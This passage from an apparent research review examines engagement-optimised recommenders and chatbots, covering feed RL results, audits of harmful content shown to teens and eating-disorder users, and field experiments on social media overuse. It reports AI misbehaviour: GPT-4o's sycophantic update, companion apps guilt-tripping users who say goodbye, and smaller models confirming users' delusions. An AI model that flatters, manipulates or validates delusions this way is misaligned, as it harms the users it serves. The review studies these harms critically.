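| *PROMISE* | +0.121% (main app), +0.131% (Lite) | Video watch time +0.431%, +0.398% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | +0.37% | Users still active on day 7 +0.19% |
| *SWIM* | +0.351% | 7-day retention measure +0.048% |

RL tuning also appears outside Kuaishou's published work. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies an RL method that generates several suggestions for the same user and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Dwell time rose by 0.23% in the paper's production test.

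These small percentages apply to a very large base. Kuaishou's main feed has over 400 million daily users who spend more than two hours a day in the app. A gain of 0.351% on two hours is about 25 seconds per person, or some 2.8 million hours a day if the company gave the change to everyone. Each gain also comes on top of years of earlier optimisation.

### Notifications

*Horizon* (2018), Facebook's description of its reinforcement learning software, explains how the company used deep Q-learning to decide whether to send or drop each notification. The model estimates the total future reward from each option, Q(send) and Q(drop), and a notification is worth sending when Q(send) is well above Q(drop). Reward comes from people's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

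Before Facebook used reinforcement learning (RL) for notifications, it filtered them with models that predicted clicks one message at a time. RL suits the problem because messages affect one another. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a visit to the app usually results from a series of notifications and their spacing, and that maximising immediate engagement can harm long-term engagement. Optimising over a longer period may therefore mean fewer interruptions. But the same system can also learn when a particular person is bored and least able to ignore a notification, because Q(send), the estimated cumulative reward from sending, is high at those moments.

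Current push notification systems also choose the content. Kuaishou's *HGenPush* (2026) generates video recommendations for notifications, and it raised the click rate by 1.577%, the number of daily users by 0.181% and time in the app by 0.148%.

### Games and gambling

Public evidence is much thinner for games. In 2017, researchers at the games publisher Electronic Arts proposed matching players to minimise the chance that they would stop playing. Games usually match players of equal skill, on the assumption that fair games are the most fun. The proposed system instead uses players' recent wins and losses to predict how likely each is to quit after each possible pairing, then chooses the pairings with the lowest total risk of quitting. A player on a losing streak might then get an easy opponent. The researchers tested the system in simulations based on real match data, which doesn't establish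 that any game used it.

Another Electronic Arts team did report a live test the same year. The team adjusted the difficulty of a mobile puzzle game to keep people playing for as long as possible, planning for their expected progress through all the levels. It reported up to 9% more engagement, with no clear change in spending.

The best-known example of matchmaking for profit is a patent that Activision, another publisher, obtained in 2017. It describes a system that could pair a novice with an expert who used a purchasable weapon, in the hope that the novice would buy one. Activision said it had not put the system into any game. Patents are poor evidence of what a company does, because they describe what it wants to be able to stop others from doing.

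For gambling, the public claims come mostly from firms that sell marketing software to casinos and bookmakers. These firms advertise software that automatically selects each customer's next bonus or offer, but they seldom say whether it uses a learned policy or rules that a marketing team wrote, and they have a reason to exaggerate. A bonus system rewarded for deposits could learn to target people who can't stop gambling, since they deposit a lot. Evidence from operators' own records is needed to establish whether deployed systems have learned to do this.

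### Chai: longer conversations and more return visits

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) state that a social chatbot should optimise engagement and entertainment. They paired a language model with 6 billion parameters with a reward model trained on what users did. In the basic version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message and bad if the conversation ended there.

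The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app displayed the one that the reward model rated highest. The chatbot was not trained on these ratings, which limits how far the displayed replies can shift. If the chatbot gives a certain kind of reply once in a thousand times, choosing the best of four can raise that to at most about four in a thousand, whereas RL could make it the usual reply. Irvine and colleagues describe their method as a first step towards RL.

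Even so, the effects were far larger than on the feeds. A reward model trained on 12 million examples lengthened conversations by about 51%. In a separate test, the researchers followed new users for thirty days under three reward models:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
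| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative, so if 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, 13% would have stayed with the best one. All three reward models were based only on the user's next few actions, yet they changed how many users remained a month later, so a short-term target can evidently produce long-term engagement without any planning. The target that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three for retention, which fits the idea that some of what prolongs a conversation doesn't make people want to return.

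Reward models that predicted users' explicit star ratings worked less well, lengthening conversations by less than 10%. About 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, so they contained little information about which replies people preferred.

The paper is a rough draft with several numbers still missing. In the abstract, Irvine and colleagues claim an increase of up to 70% in conversation length, but the largest figure in their results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot. They measured only behaviour, so the retention figures would look the same whether users stayed because the characters became funnier or because they became harder to say goodbye to.

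### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a longer explanation on 2 May. The company acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

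According to that explanation, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Williams and colleagues had produced this kind of feedback gaming with simulated users a few months earlier. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the new reward, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy it caused.

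OpenAI said that its standard evaluations before release looked good and that users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and released it anyway. In November 2025, the *New York Times* reported that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily with the new version, and that staff responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too prone to flatter users and prolong conversations. If that is right, engagement was both part of the training reward and a reason to choose this version over others.

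The episode is the best public evidence that a deployed chatbot trained partly on users' approval learned to exploit their liking for flattery. It doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable users, since the flattery was noticeable to almost everyone, which is also why OpenAI withdrew the model so quickly.

### What developers say they want

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention, and that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came to do. It added that it looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Cai and colleagues likewise hold that retention reflects satisfaction, and Chen and colleagues interpret an increase in videos watched as a sign of more enjoyment. These companies mostly agree that users' welfare is the goal, but they measure it by behaviour that compulsion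 would also produce.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that a platform is failing its users' long-term preferences if many of them regret their time on it or report a loss of self-control, and that outside surveys could reveal this. A company could run such a survey in the A/B tests it already uses for watch time, then compare the change in regret with the change in minutes.

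### Do deployed systems look ahead?

Engineers differ in emphasis on how common planning is. *RecoMind* (2025) describes traditional recommenders as typically "greedy one-step models", and Wu and colleagues report that most deployed rankers, including those at Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, use a formula to combine predictions of individual user responses. On this view, fears about systems that cultivate a habit over months apply to very few products. The RL systems at YouTube and Kuaishou are exceptions, but most of them plan only hours or days ahead.

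The way companies develop these formulas weakens the reassurance. A typical one is

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where s₁ might be the predicted chance of a like and s₂ the predicted watch time. Nothing in it looks ahead. But engineers try different weights on live users, keep those that raise retention or total time, and start again from there, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

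The length of a test limits which effects it can select for. Kuaishou's tests of its generative recommenders mostly lasted seven days, and a habit that takes three months to form would add little to the results of a seven-day test. A company that runs a test for months, as Kuaishou did with its retention policy, can select for slower effects. The published reports are therefore stronger evidence of selection for what brings people back within days or weeks than of selection for slow changes in what they want.

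### From engagement to exploitation

None of these reports on feeds and notifications shows that a system earns its reward by exploiting users' weaknesses. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a rise in time spent could come from content that is more interesting or merely harder to put down. A small rise in retention doesn't settle the question either, since users may keep using the app while getting less out of it.

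Averages also don't show how a gain is distributed. A gain of 25 seconds a day could mean that everyone watched slightly more of something good, or that one person in sixty watched for an extra 25 minutes while nobody else changed. If those people were trying to go to sleep during the extra 25 minutes, the average would not show the harm that critics worry about. The companies could find out by breaking down their results by hour, content and previous use, and by asking the users with the largest increases whether they wanted to watch more.

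## Outside audits: how feeds and chatbots treat vulnerable users

Developers mostly publish averages over millions of users, so outside researchers run audits to find out what a system shows people who are very young, ill or lonely. They use the product themselves or collect records from people who do.

In a *scripted-account* audit, researchers open new accounts and operate them by fixed rules. They might register an account as a 13-year-old's and have it linger on every video about dieting. Because the researchers control everything the account does, they can run two accounts that differ in one respect and compare the feeds. But scripted behavior differs from a real teenager's, and platforms may detect it. According to *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), platforms easily flag crude synthetic accounts, which makes the resulting data unrepresentative.

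In a *data donation*, users give researchers their own histories. These show what real people saw, but the donors are volunteers and may not be typical users. Each feed also reflects the system and the user's past choices, so it is hard to tell which produced a given pattern.

Researchers usually audit a chatbot by holding *scripted conversations* with it, often with a second language model playing the user. This lets them present the same crisis to many chatbots. However, most of these conversations are short, and a simulated user doesn't grow attached to a chatbot over months.

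### Accounts posing as teenagers

Several audits of what teenagers see online measured how long harmful content took to appear. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that TikTok showed simulated teenagers suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within 8 minutes. Videos about mental health or body image appeared every 39 seconds, though this broad category could include helpful videos.

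These times are hard to interpret without a comparison. If an ordinary new account also meets such a video within minutes, the cause may be how common the videos are rather than anything the system has learned about the user. Chance can also affect the results when an audit uses few accounts. One audit used five accounts posing as 13-year-old girls, and Amnesty International used 40 accounts. The dataset behind *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) covers 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok.

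Researchers have also compared accounts of users of different ages. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) reports that accounts Eltaher and colleagues registered as 13-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram encountered harmful content sooner and more often than accounts registered with older ages. But *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) cites an audit of TikTok in which the rates for youth and adult accounts were nearly identical. Both results reflect poorly on the platforms' age protections, which should have made the rate lower for teenagers, but neither establishes that the ranking systems had learned to target young users.

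What an account watches seems to matter more. The *Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts in 2021 and found that watch time played a central role in what they were shown next. In January 2026, Jamie and colleagues tested this with 30 new accounts over seven days. Half of the accounts first searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". A language model then checked whether each recommended video was about mental health, and the account followed one of three rules:

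| What the account did | Share of its feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched mental-health videos for 25 extra seconds, skipped the rest | About 45% |
| Watched every video for 6–8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skipped mental-health videos after about 7 seconds, watched the rest longer | 11–13% |

At 40 videos a day, that is about 18 mental-health videos versus about five. The wording of the search had little effect on these totals but changed the mix. Among accounts that lingered on mental-health videos, those that had searched for help got more supportive than potentially harmful content, while those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful content. Every group got some potentially harmful videos. Most of these encouraged self-diagnosis or forced cheerfulness, and slightly fewer concerned suicide or self-harm.

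Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect even on accounts that avoid the subject. Their design can't establish this because every account made such a search, so the 11–13% could be what any new American account sees. Their labels were also rough. In a check of 100 videos, the model's labels for harmful videos matched a person's only moderately well.

The feed's response to watch time is consistent with a ranking trained on watch time, but also with an engineer's rule to show more of whatever people watch. The harmful videos come from creators, much as a chatbot's habits can come from its training text. The audit shows that lingering on a video brings more like it, whatever the reason for lingering, so a frightened person who can't look away and a student writing an essay on depression would get similar feeds.

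### The feeds of people with eating disorders

Scripts can only imitate an illness. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, instead collected the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people. Over one month, TikTok delivered 1.03 million videos to them. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes how much more of each kind the first group's algorithms delivered:

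| Type of video | Increase for users with eating disorders | Ratio to healthy users |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic eating-disorder content | +4,343% | 44 |

The last figure is startling, but its importance depends on how rare such videos are. Suppose a healthy user gets one in every 100,000 videos. A user with an eating disorder would then get about one in 2,300. The participants received roughly 375 videos a day on average, so this would mean one toxic video every six days. Dieting videos have a lower ratio but are probably far more common, and could add up to more exposure. (That daily average is also high. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites a median of about 90 videos a day for TikTok users, so at least some of the participants were very heavy users.)

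Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) argue in their research review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, that active engagement doesn't fully explain why TikTok shows people with eating disorders more dieting videos. These users were much more likely to be shown such videos, but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them, for instance by liking them. The reviewers suspect that passive signals such as watch time explain the difference. Someone with anorexia may stare at a video about fasting without enjoying it or pressing "like".

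This fits the results from scripted accounts, but likes are only some of a user's deliberate actions. Searches, follows and shares could also explain part of the gap, as could other differences between the two groups. A month of records can't establish whether the feed worsened the illness or reflected it. That would require studies that track users' health over time.

The two groups spent statistically identical amounts of time on TikTok, but those with eating disorders found it substantially harder to stop. In interviews cited in the review, adolescents recovering from anorexia said they knew an algorithm was choosing the videos but still struggled to avoid the triggering ones.

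### Holding the user's choices fixed

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit designed to separate a recommender's effect from its user's. The audit covered political videos, but its method could also be used to study vulnerable users.

They started with browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories, oversampling people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed the recommendations by fixed rules, such as always playing the video at the top of the sidebar. The researchers calculated

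user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched.

On average, the accounts that accepted YouTube's suggestions watched more moderate videos than the real people did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A recommender that pulled people towards extremes would have produced the opposite result. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

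This finding and the eating-disorder study's can both be true because the two studies answer different questions. Suppose 20 of a patient's next 60 videos are about dieting. An account that copies her history and then accepts every suggestion gets 12, and a healthy person's account gets 3. The recommender hasn't pushed the patient further than she went by herself, but it has given the account with her history four times as many dieting videos as the healthy person's account. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare the 20 with the 12. Griffiths and colleagues compare feeds like the 12 and the 3, but couldn't hold anything else constant.

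The counterfactual method also treats whatever the person watched as a preference. That is reasonable for someone who seeks out political videos, but not for someone with a self-control problem. If a patient keeps opening dieting videos that she wants to avoid, the calculation attributes them to her preferences rather than to the recommender, even if the recommender keeps offering them because she can't resist. Her first 60 videos may also have been YouTube's suggestions. The quick forgetting helps only people who manage to change what they watch.

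Hosseinmardi and colleagues' results are good evidence against the idea that a recommender pushes everyone towards extremes. But they date from after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm, and may not apply to short-video feeds, where the next item starts without a click.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Some users of chatbots that act as friends or partners say goodbye before they leave, which gives researchers an unusually clear sign of what the user wants. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

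They then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
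| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that companion apps don't inevitably manipulate users. But it differs from the other apps in its purpose, its design and how it makes money, so the comparison can't single out any of these as the reason.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

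| Reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, in role-play | 13.4% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70 |

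(Another 3.2% of manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic that the experiments didn't test. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The most effective reply was a hook: "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent over 15 times as many messages as those who got a neutral goodbye, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14-fold. Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect. Anger, as when people told the companion off, helped explain the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

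A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people found that the hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. The hook raised curiosity but not enjoyment. It added less than two minutes to a paid session with an unfamiliar chatbot, so these experiments don't measure how it affects people who say goodnight to the same companion chatbot every evening.

They do show that training a chatbot on message counts could reward the hook, which earns more messages than a neutral goodbye, apparently without making more users want to quit. It is doubtful that any app learned the hook this way, because it was one of the rarer tactics. The two most common tactics, complaining that the user was leaving early and claiming to need the user, brought the fewest extra messages. If the apps had optimised well for messages after a goodbye, they should have used the more effective tactics more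 often.

Chai also doesn't fit a simple link from engagement training to guilt trips, which would predict a higher rate than it had. Its developers have openly described choosing replies that keep users talking, yet its rate was the lowest of the five commercial apps. Its methods may have changed since 2023, and rewards for retention may discourage clinginess.

The manipulative replies could instead come from the text the model was trained on. Fiction and online role-play contain many possessive lovers, and a model that has learned to continue such stories might well write a reply in which its character grabs the user's arm. Designers may also have asked for a needy personality. On Character.ai, users write the characters, so they may have written in some of the manipulation themselves. Even then, engagement could influence the replies users see without the model being trained on it. De Freitas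 and colleagues chose popular characters that appeared on the screen, and if an app promotes the characters people talk to most, it selects for whatever makes a character hard to leave. The researchers leave open how the behaviour arose and whether the designers knew about it.

### Replies to distress over several weeks

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond throughout a conversation, not only when users say goodbye. It analysed about 47,000 messages from 531 transcripts. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 145 of these, and the other 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. A language model sorted the users' messages into five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven types, such as advice or follow-up questions.

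The researchers then used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. If a chatbot often answers distress with a question, the method assigns that reply a high value. The estimated chance of reply a in state s is proportional to

exp Q(s, a),

where Q is the long-run value of the reply. This "effective reward" is not the one the company used. A chatbot that copied kind characters from novels would look as though someone had rewarded it for kindness. Overall, the estimates were also very close to a simple count of how often each reply followed each state.

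When users disclosed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give practical support such as advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 became about 8 points less likely each week to ask a follow-up question about internal distress. It set more boundaries and referred people elsewhere more often.

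An engagement objective would not obviously teach a chatbot to ask fewer questions and refer people elsewhere. The drift also doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was learning from its users through training, since its training had presumably ended before the study began. But it had a memory of earlier sessions, which could have changed its replies. The users' states stayed much the same from week to week, though what they disclosed may have become more serious in ways the categories didn't capture.

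Differences between users were less consistent. When people described distress caused by outside events, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of those with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. Replika asked such people more questions when the distress was internal, and agreed with their beliefs less often. Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because some groups were very small. The comparisons are only weak evidence that companions respond differently to vulnerable users, and they don't show whether any company trained them to do so.

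### Chatbots facing delusion and distress

Chatbots can also reinforce a false belief. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion to create 30 fictional people. Some believed that an AI was sentient or that they had a spiritual mission. A separate language model played these people in 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. Each person had two versions, one with the delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the false belief.

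GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The smaller models also became less likely to direct people to help. In the last stage of the conversation, when the person talked about self-harm or harming others, OLMo-3-7B suggested help in 37% of replies when there was no delusion and 8% when there was one.

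When the researchers asked the models to assess the person's distress, the models recognised it in at least 88% of replies at this stage, with or without a delusion. They seem to have gone wrong by going along with the person's story. After several replies that supported a spiritual mission, a model tended to treat self-harm as part of the mission too.

Aquilina and colleagues hypothesize that the better models were trained on examples that reward comforting a person without endorsing the belief, but other differences between the models could explain the gap. All the users were simulated, and the conversations ended after 16 turns.

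The result complicates the case against engagement objectives. The worst performers were general-purpose models that anyone can download, rather than companion apps built to hold attention, and the audit doesn't link their behaviour to clicks or return visits. Chatbots can also become agreeable through training on annotators' preferences or by imitating the polite way people write to each other. Training one of these models on users' thumbs-up ratings could make this existing tendency worse, as Williams and colleagues' simulations suggest.

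### What rewards and logs would settle

The quickest way to check why a companion app's chatbot begs users to stay is to read its instructions and character descriptions. If they include a direction to do so, someone wrote the behaviour. If they don't, researchers could send the same goodbye messages to copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. Guilt trips that appear before any engagement training have another source, most likely the training text. A sharp rise after engagement training would point to the engagement reward, which researchers could confirm by retraining the model without it.

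Access to a reward model would allow a simpler test. Researchers could have it score pairs of chatbot goodbyes that are identical except that one contains a guilt trip. If the version with the guilt trip reliably scored higher, training would push the chatbot towards guilt trips, whether or not the company intended this. Outsiders can already trace when a behaviour appeared in open models such as OLMo, whose developer publishes training data and intermediate versions.

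The most useful records for auditing feeds are how long each person watched each video and how the system scored the videos it could have shown instead. Researchers could use these to recalculate a patient's rankings without the predicted watch time. If most of the extra dieting videos disappeared, the engagement objective would be responsible for them. If they remained, her follows and searches or the supply of videos would explain them better. Companies can make such comparisons without outsiders, as Meta did when it studied the feeds of vulnerable teenagers.

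Even complete logs show only how people reacted to the feed they were given. A different feed would have led to different reactions, and then to different recommendations. To learn what people would do under another objective, someone has to change the ranking for real users.

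## Field experiments: changing people's use or the ranking objective

A field experiment changes something for randomly chosen people in their ordinary lives. If they later differ from everyone else by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference. Most experiments on social media have changed how much people use it. A few have changed how a system ranks what people see, which is more directly relevant to engagement objectives.

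### Paying people to put the phone down

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, define addiction as a combination of self-control problems and habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow. To measure both, they recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones to record their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

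For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

Some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, could set a daily time limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override them immediately. Participants earned nothing by setting limits, yet 78% still had limits strict enough to matter in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

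The payment separates habit from ordinary preference. If people just liked their apps, they would use them less while each hour cost them $2.50, then return to their usual level once the payments ended. Both groups faced the same conditions after that, so the remaining gap must come from their earlier behaviour. The gap doesn't show that the habit is bad. Someone who practises the guitar every day also wants to play more, and some participants may have used Facebook less because they had lost touch with people there.

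Letting people set limits on their own future use tests for self-control problems. People whose use already matches their plans gain nothing from the limits, but someone who plans at dinner to be asleep by eleven may want help keeping to that plan. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits.

Participants may have set limits partly to please the researchers, whose surveys guided them through the process. Only 5% had used any such tool before. But the limits were still reducing use by 19 minutes a day six weeks after the last survey, and people who had said they wanted to cut down set stricter limits. A more practical problem is that about half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone.

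### From 22 minutes to a third of all use

Allcott and colleagues' best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They didn't observe this figure directly. It comes from a model that assumes the limits removed self-control problems completely, which would make the immediate effect of those problems about 24 minutes a day. Habit then adds to it, because each unwanted minute makes later use more tempting. In their estimates, this roughly doubles the effect in the long run, as if every minute of unwanted use led to another half-minute, which led to another quarter, and so on:

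24 + 12 + 6 + … = 48 minutes a day,

which is 31% of 153.

If this is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16% reduction is therefore a firmer result than the 31%, although most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave more than 31%.

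The average also combines very different people. According to a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), also called *Digital addiction*, the model attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The control group underestimated its future use by only 4%, so people could foresee most of their overuse. This weakens the explanation that users stay with an app that makes them worse off because they fail to predict how their sessions will go.

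Overuse doesn't mean people would be better off without social media. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the benefit people get from a single platform start at $50 billion. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so popular, and its participants were adults with an average age of 34. Teenagers may have more trouble with self-control, but this study didn't measure that.

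We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the overuse comes from engagement objectives, because the researchers left every app's ranking alone. Participants restricted the web browser more than any other app except Facebook. A browser doesn't rank anything, though many of the sites people open in it do. People would probably spend some of the unwanted 48 minutes on any phone with an internet connection.

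### Taking the platform away

Using an app less might make people happier if they use it more than they want to. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the payment for using less raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.17. The estimate for the limits on use was 0.04, with an interval of about −0.02 to 0.10. People mainly reported better concentration. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance.

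Other trials have paid people to leave a platform altogether. In an earlier experiment by Allcott and other economists, people deactivated Facebook for four weeks, which also raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger pair of trials, published in 2025, covered about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. The five extra weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

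These effects are small but not trivial. Allcott and colleagues estimate that an effect of 0.09 is roughly 25% to 40% as large as the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and group training.

Reviews that pool many trials are less encouraging. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on social media and mental health and found an average effect not significantly different from zero. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten abstinence trials with 4,674 participants in total and found no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. But even a single well-run trial of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 0.06 standard deviations, about as large as the effects of the 2020 deactivations. The reviews are good evidence against large average benefits from short breaks, but they can't rule out small ones.

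Short breaks may understate the harm of social media. Someone who leaves for a month while her friends stay misses their news and invitations, which wouldn't happen if they all left. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) in which social media looked beneficial when people considered only their own access, but harmful once the researchers counted how it leaves people who don't use it worse off. People may also need more than six weeks to recover from lost sleep and repair neglected friendships.

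The measured effect may also be too large. Participants know they are taking a break, and those who expect it to help may report that it did. Volunteers may be unusually keen to cut down. The weeks before an election could also be a particularly good time to be off Facebook.

Deactivation removes the ranking, the videos and contact with friends all at once. If a feed makes someone miserable while messages from her sister cheer her up, the two effects could cancel out, and a null result would hide both the harm and the benefit. To separate these effects, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change what it shows.

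### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Ranking by engagement treats a click or a pause as a sign of what someone wants. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by asking 806 Twitter users directly. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

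Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets the result went the other way, and they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the other political side. Reading them made people feel angrier, but also slightly happier.

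Comparing the same person's reactions to both sets rules out the possibility that angry people simply follow angry accounts. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. So, at least for politics, the ranking that kept people on the site longer showed them tweets they wanted less. This would be expected if the algorithm was exploiting a tendency to look at quarrels. It also gives some support to Brady's theory that engagement ranking favours moral and emotional content, though the small overall preference for the algorithm shows that it served people well enough on other subjects.

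Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked about 20 tweets per user by the user's stated preferences. It contained less anger and more happiness than Twitter's feed. But most of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. People may, on reflection, want to see their opponents insulted, in which case a feed that follows their stated preferences will include those insults.

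When a user liked several tweets equally, ranking the less hostile ones higher largely solved this problem. But this goes beyond giving people what they ask for, because someone other than the user has to decide that hostility is bad. The simulation also had very few tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm. Nobody used the simulated feed, so we don't know whether people would have kept reading it.

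### Recommending for ideal preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) gave people recommendations based on either their actual or their ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained a separate model to predict each answer. New participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and the system used one of the two predictions to recommend one of the remaining ten.

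For 2,504 participants, the two models would have recommended different articles. The ideal-preference model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, for example, and less likely to suggest a celebrity paternity scandal. Everyone had to read the recommended article in the end, so the ratings include those from people who weren't keen on it.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
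|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
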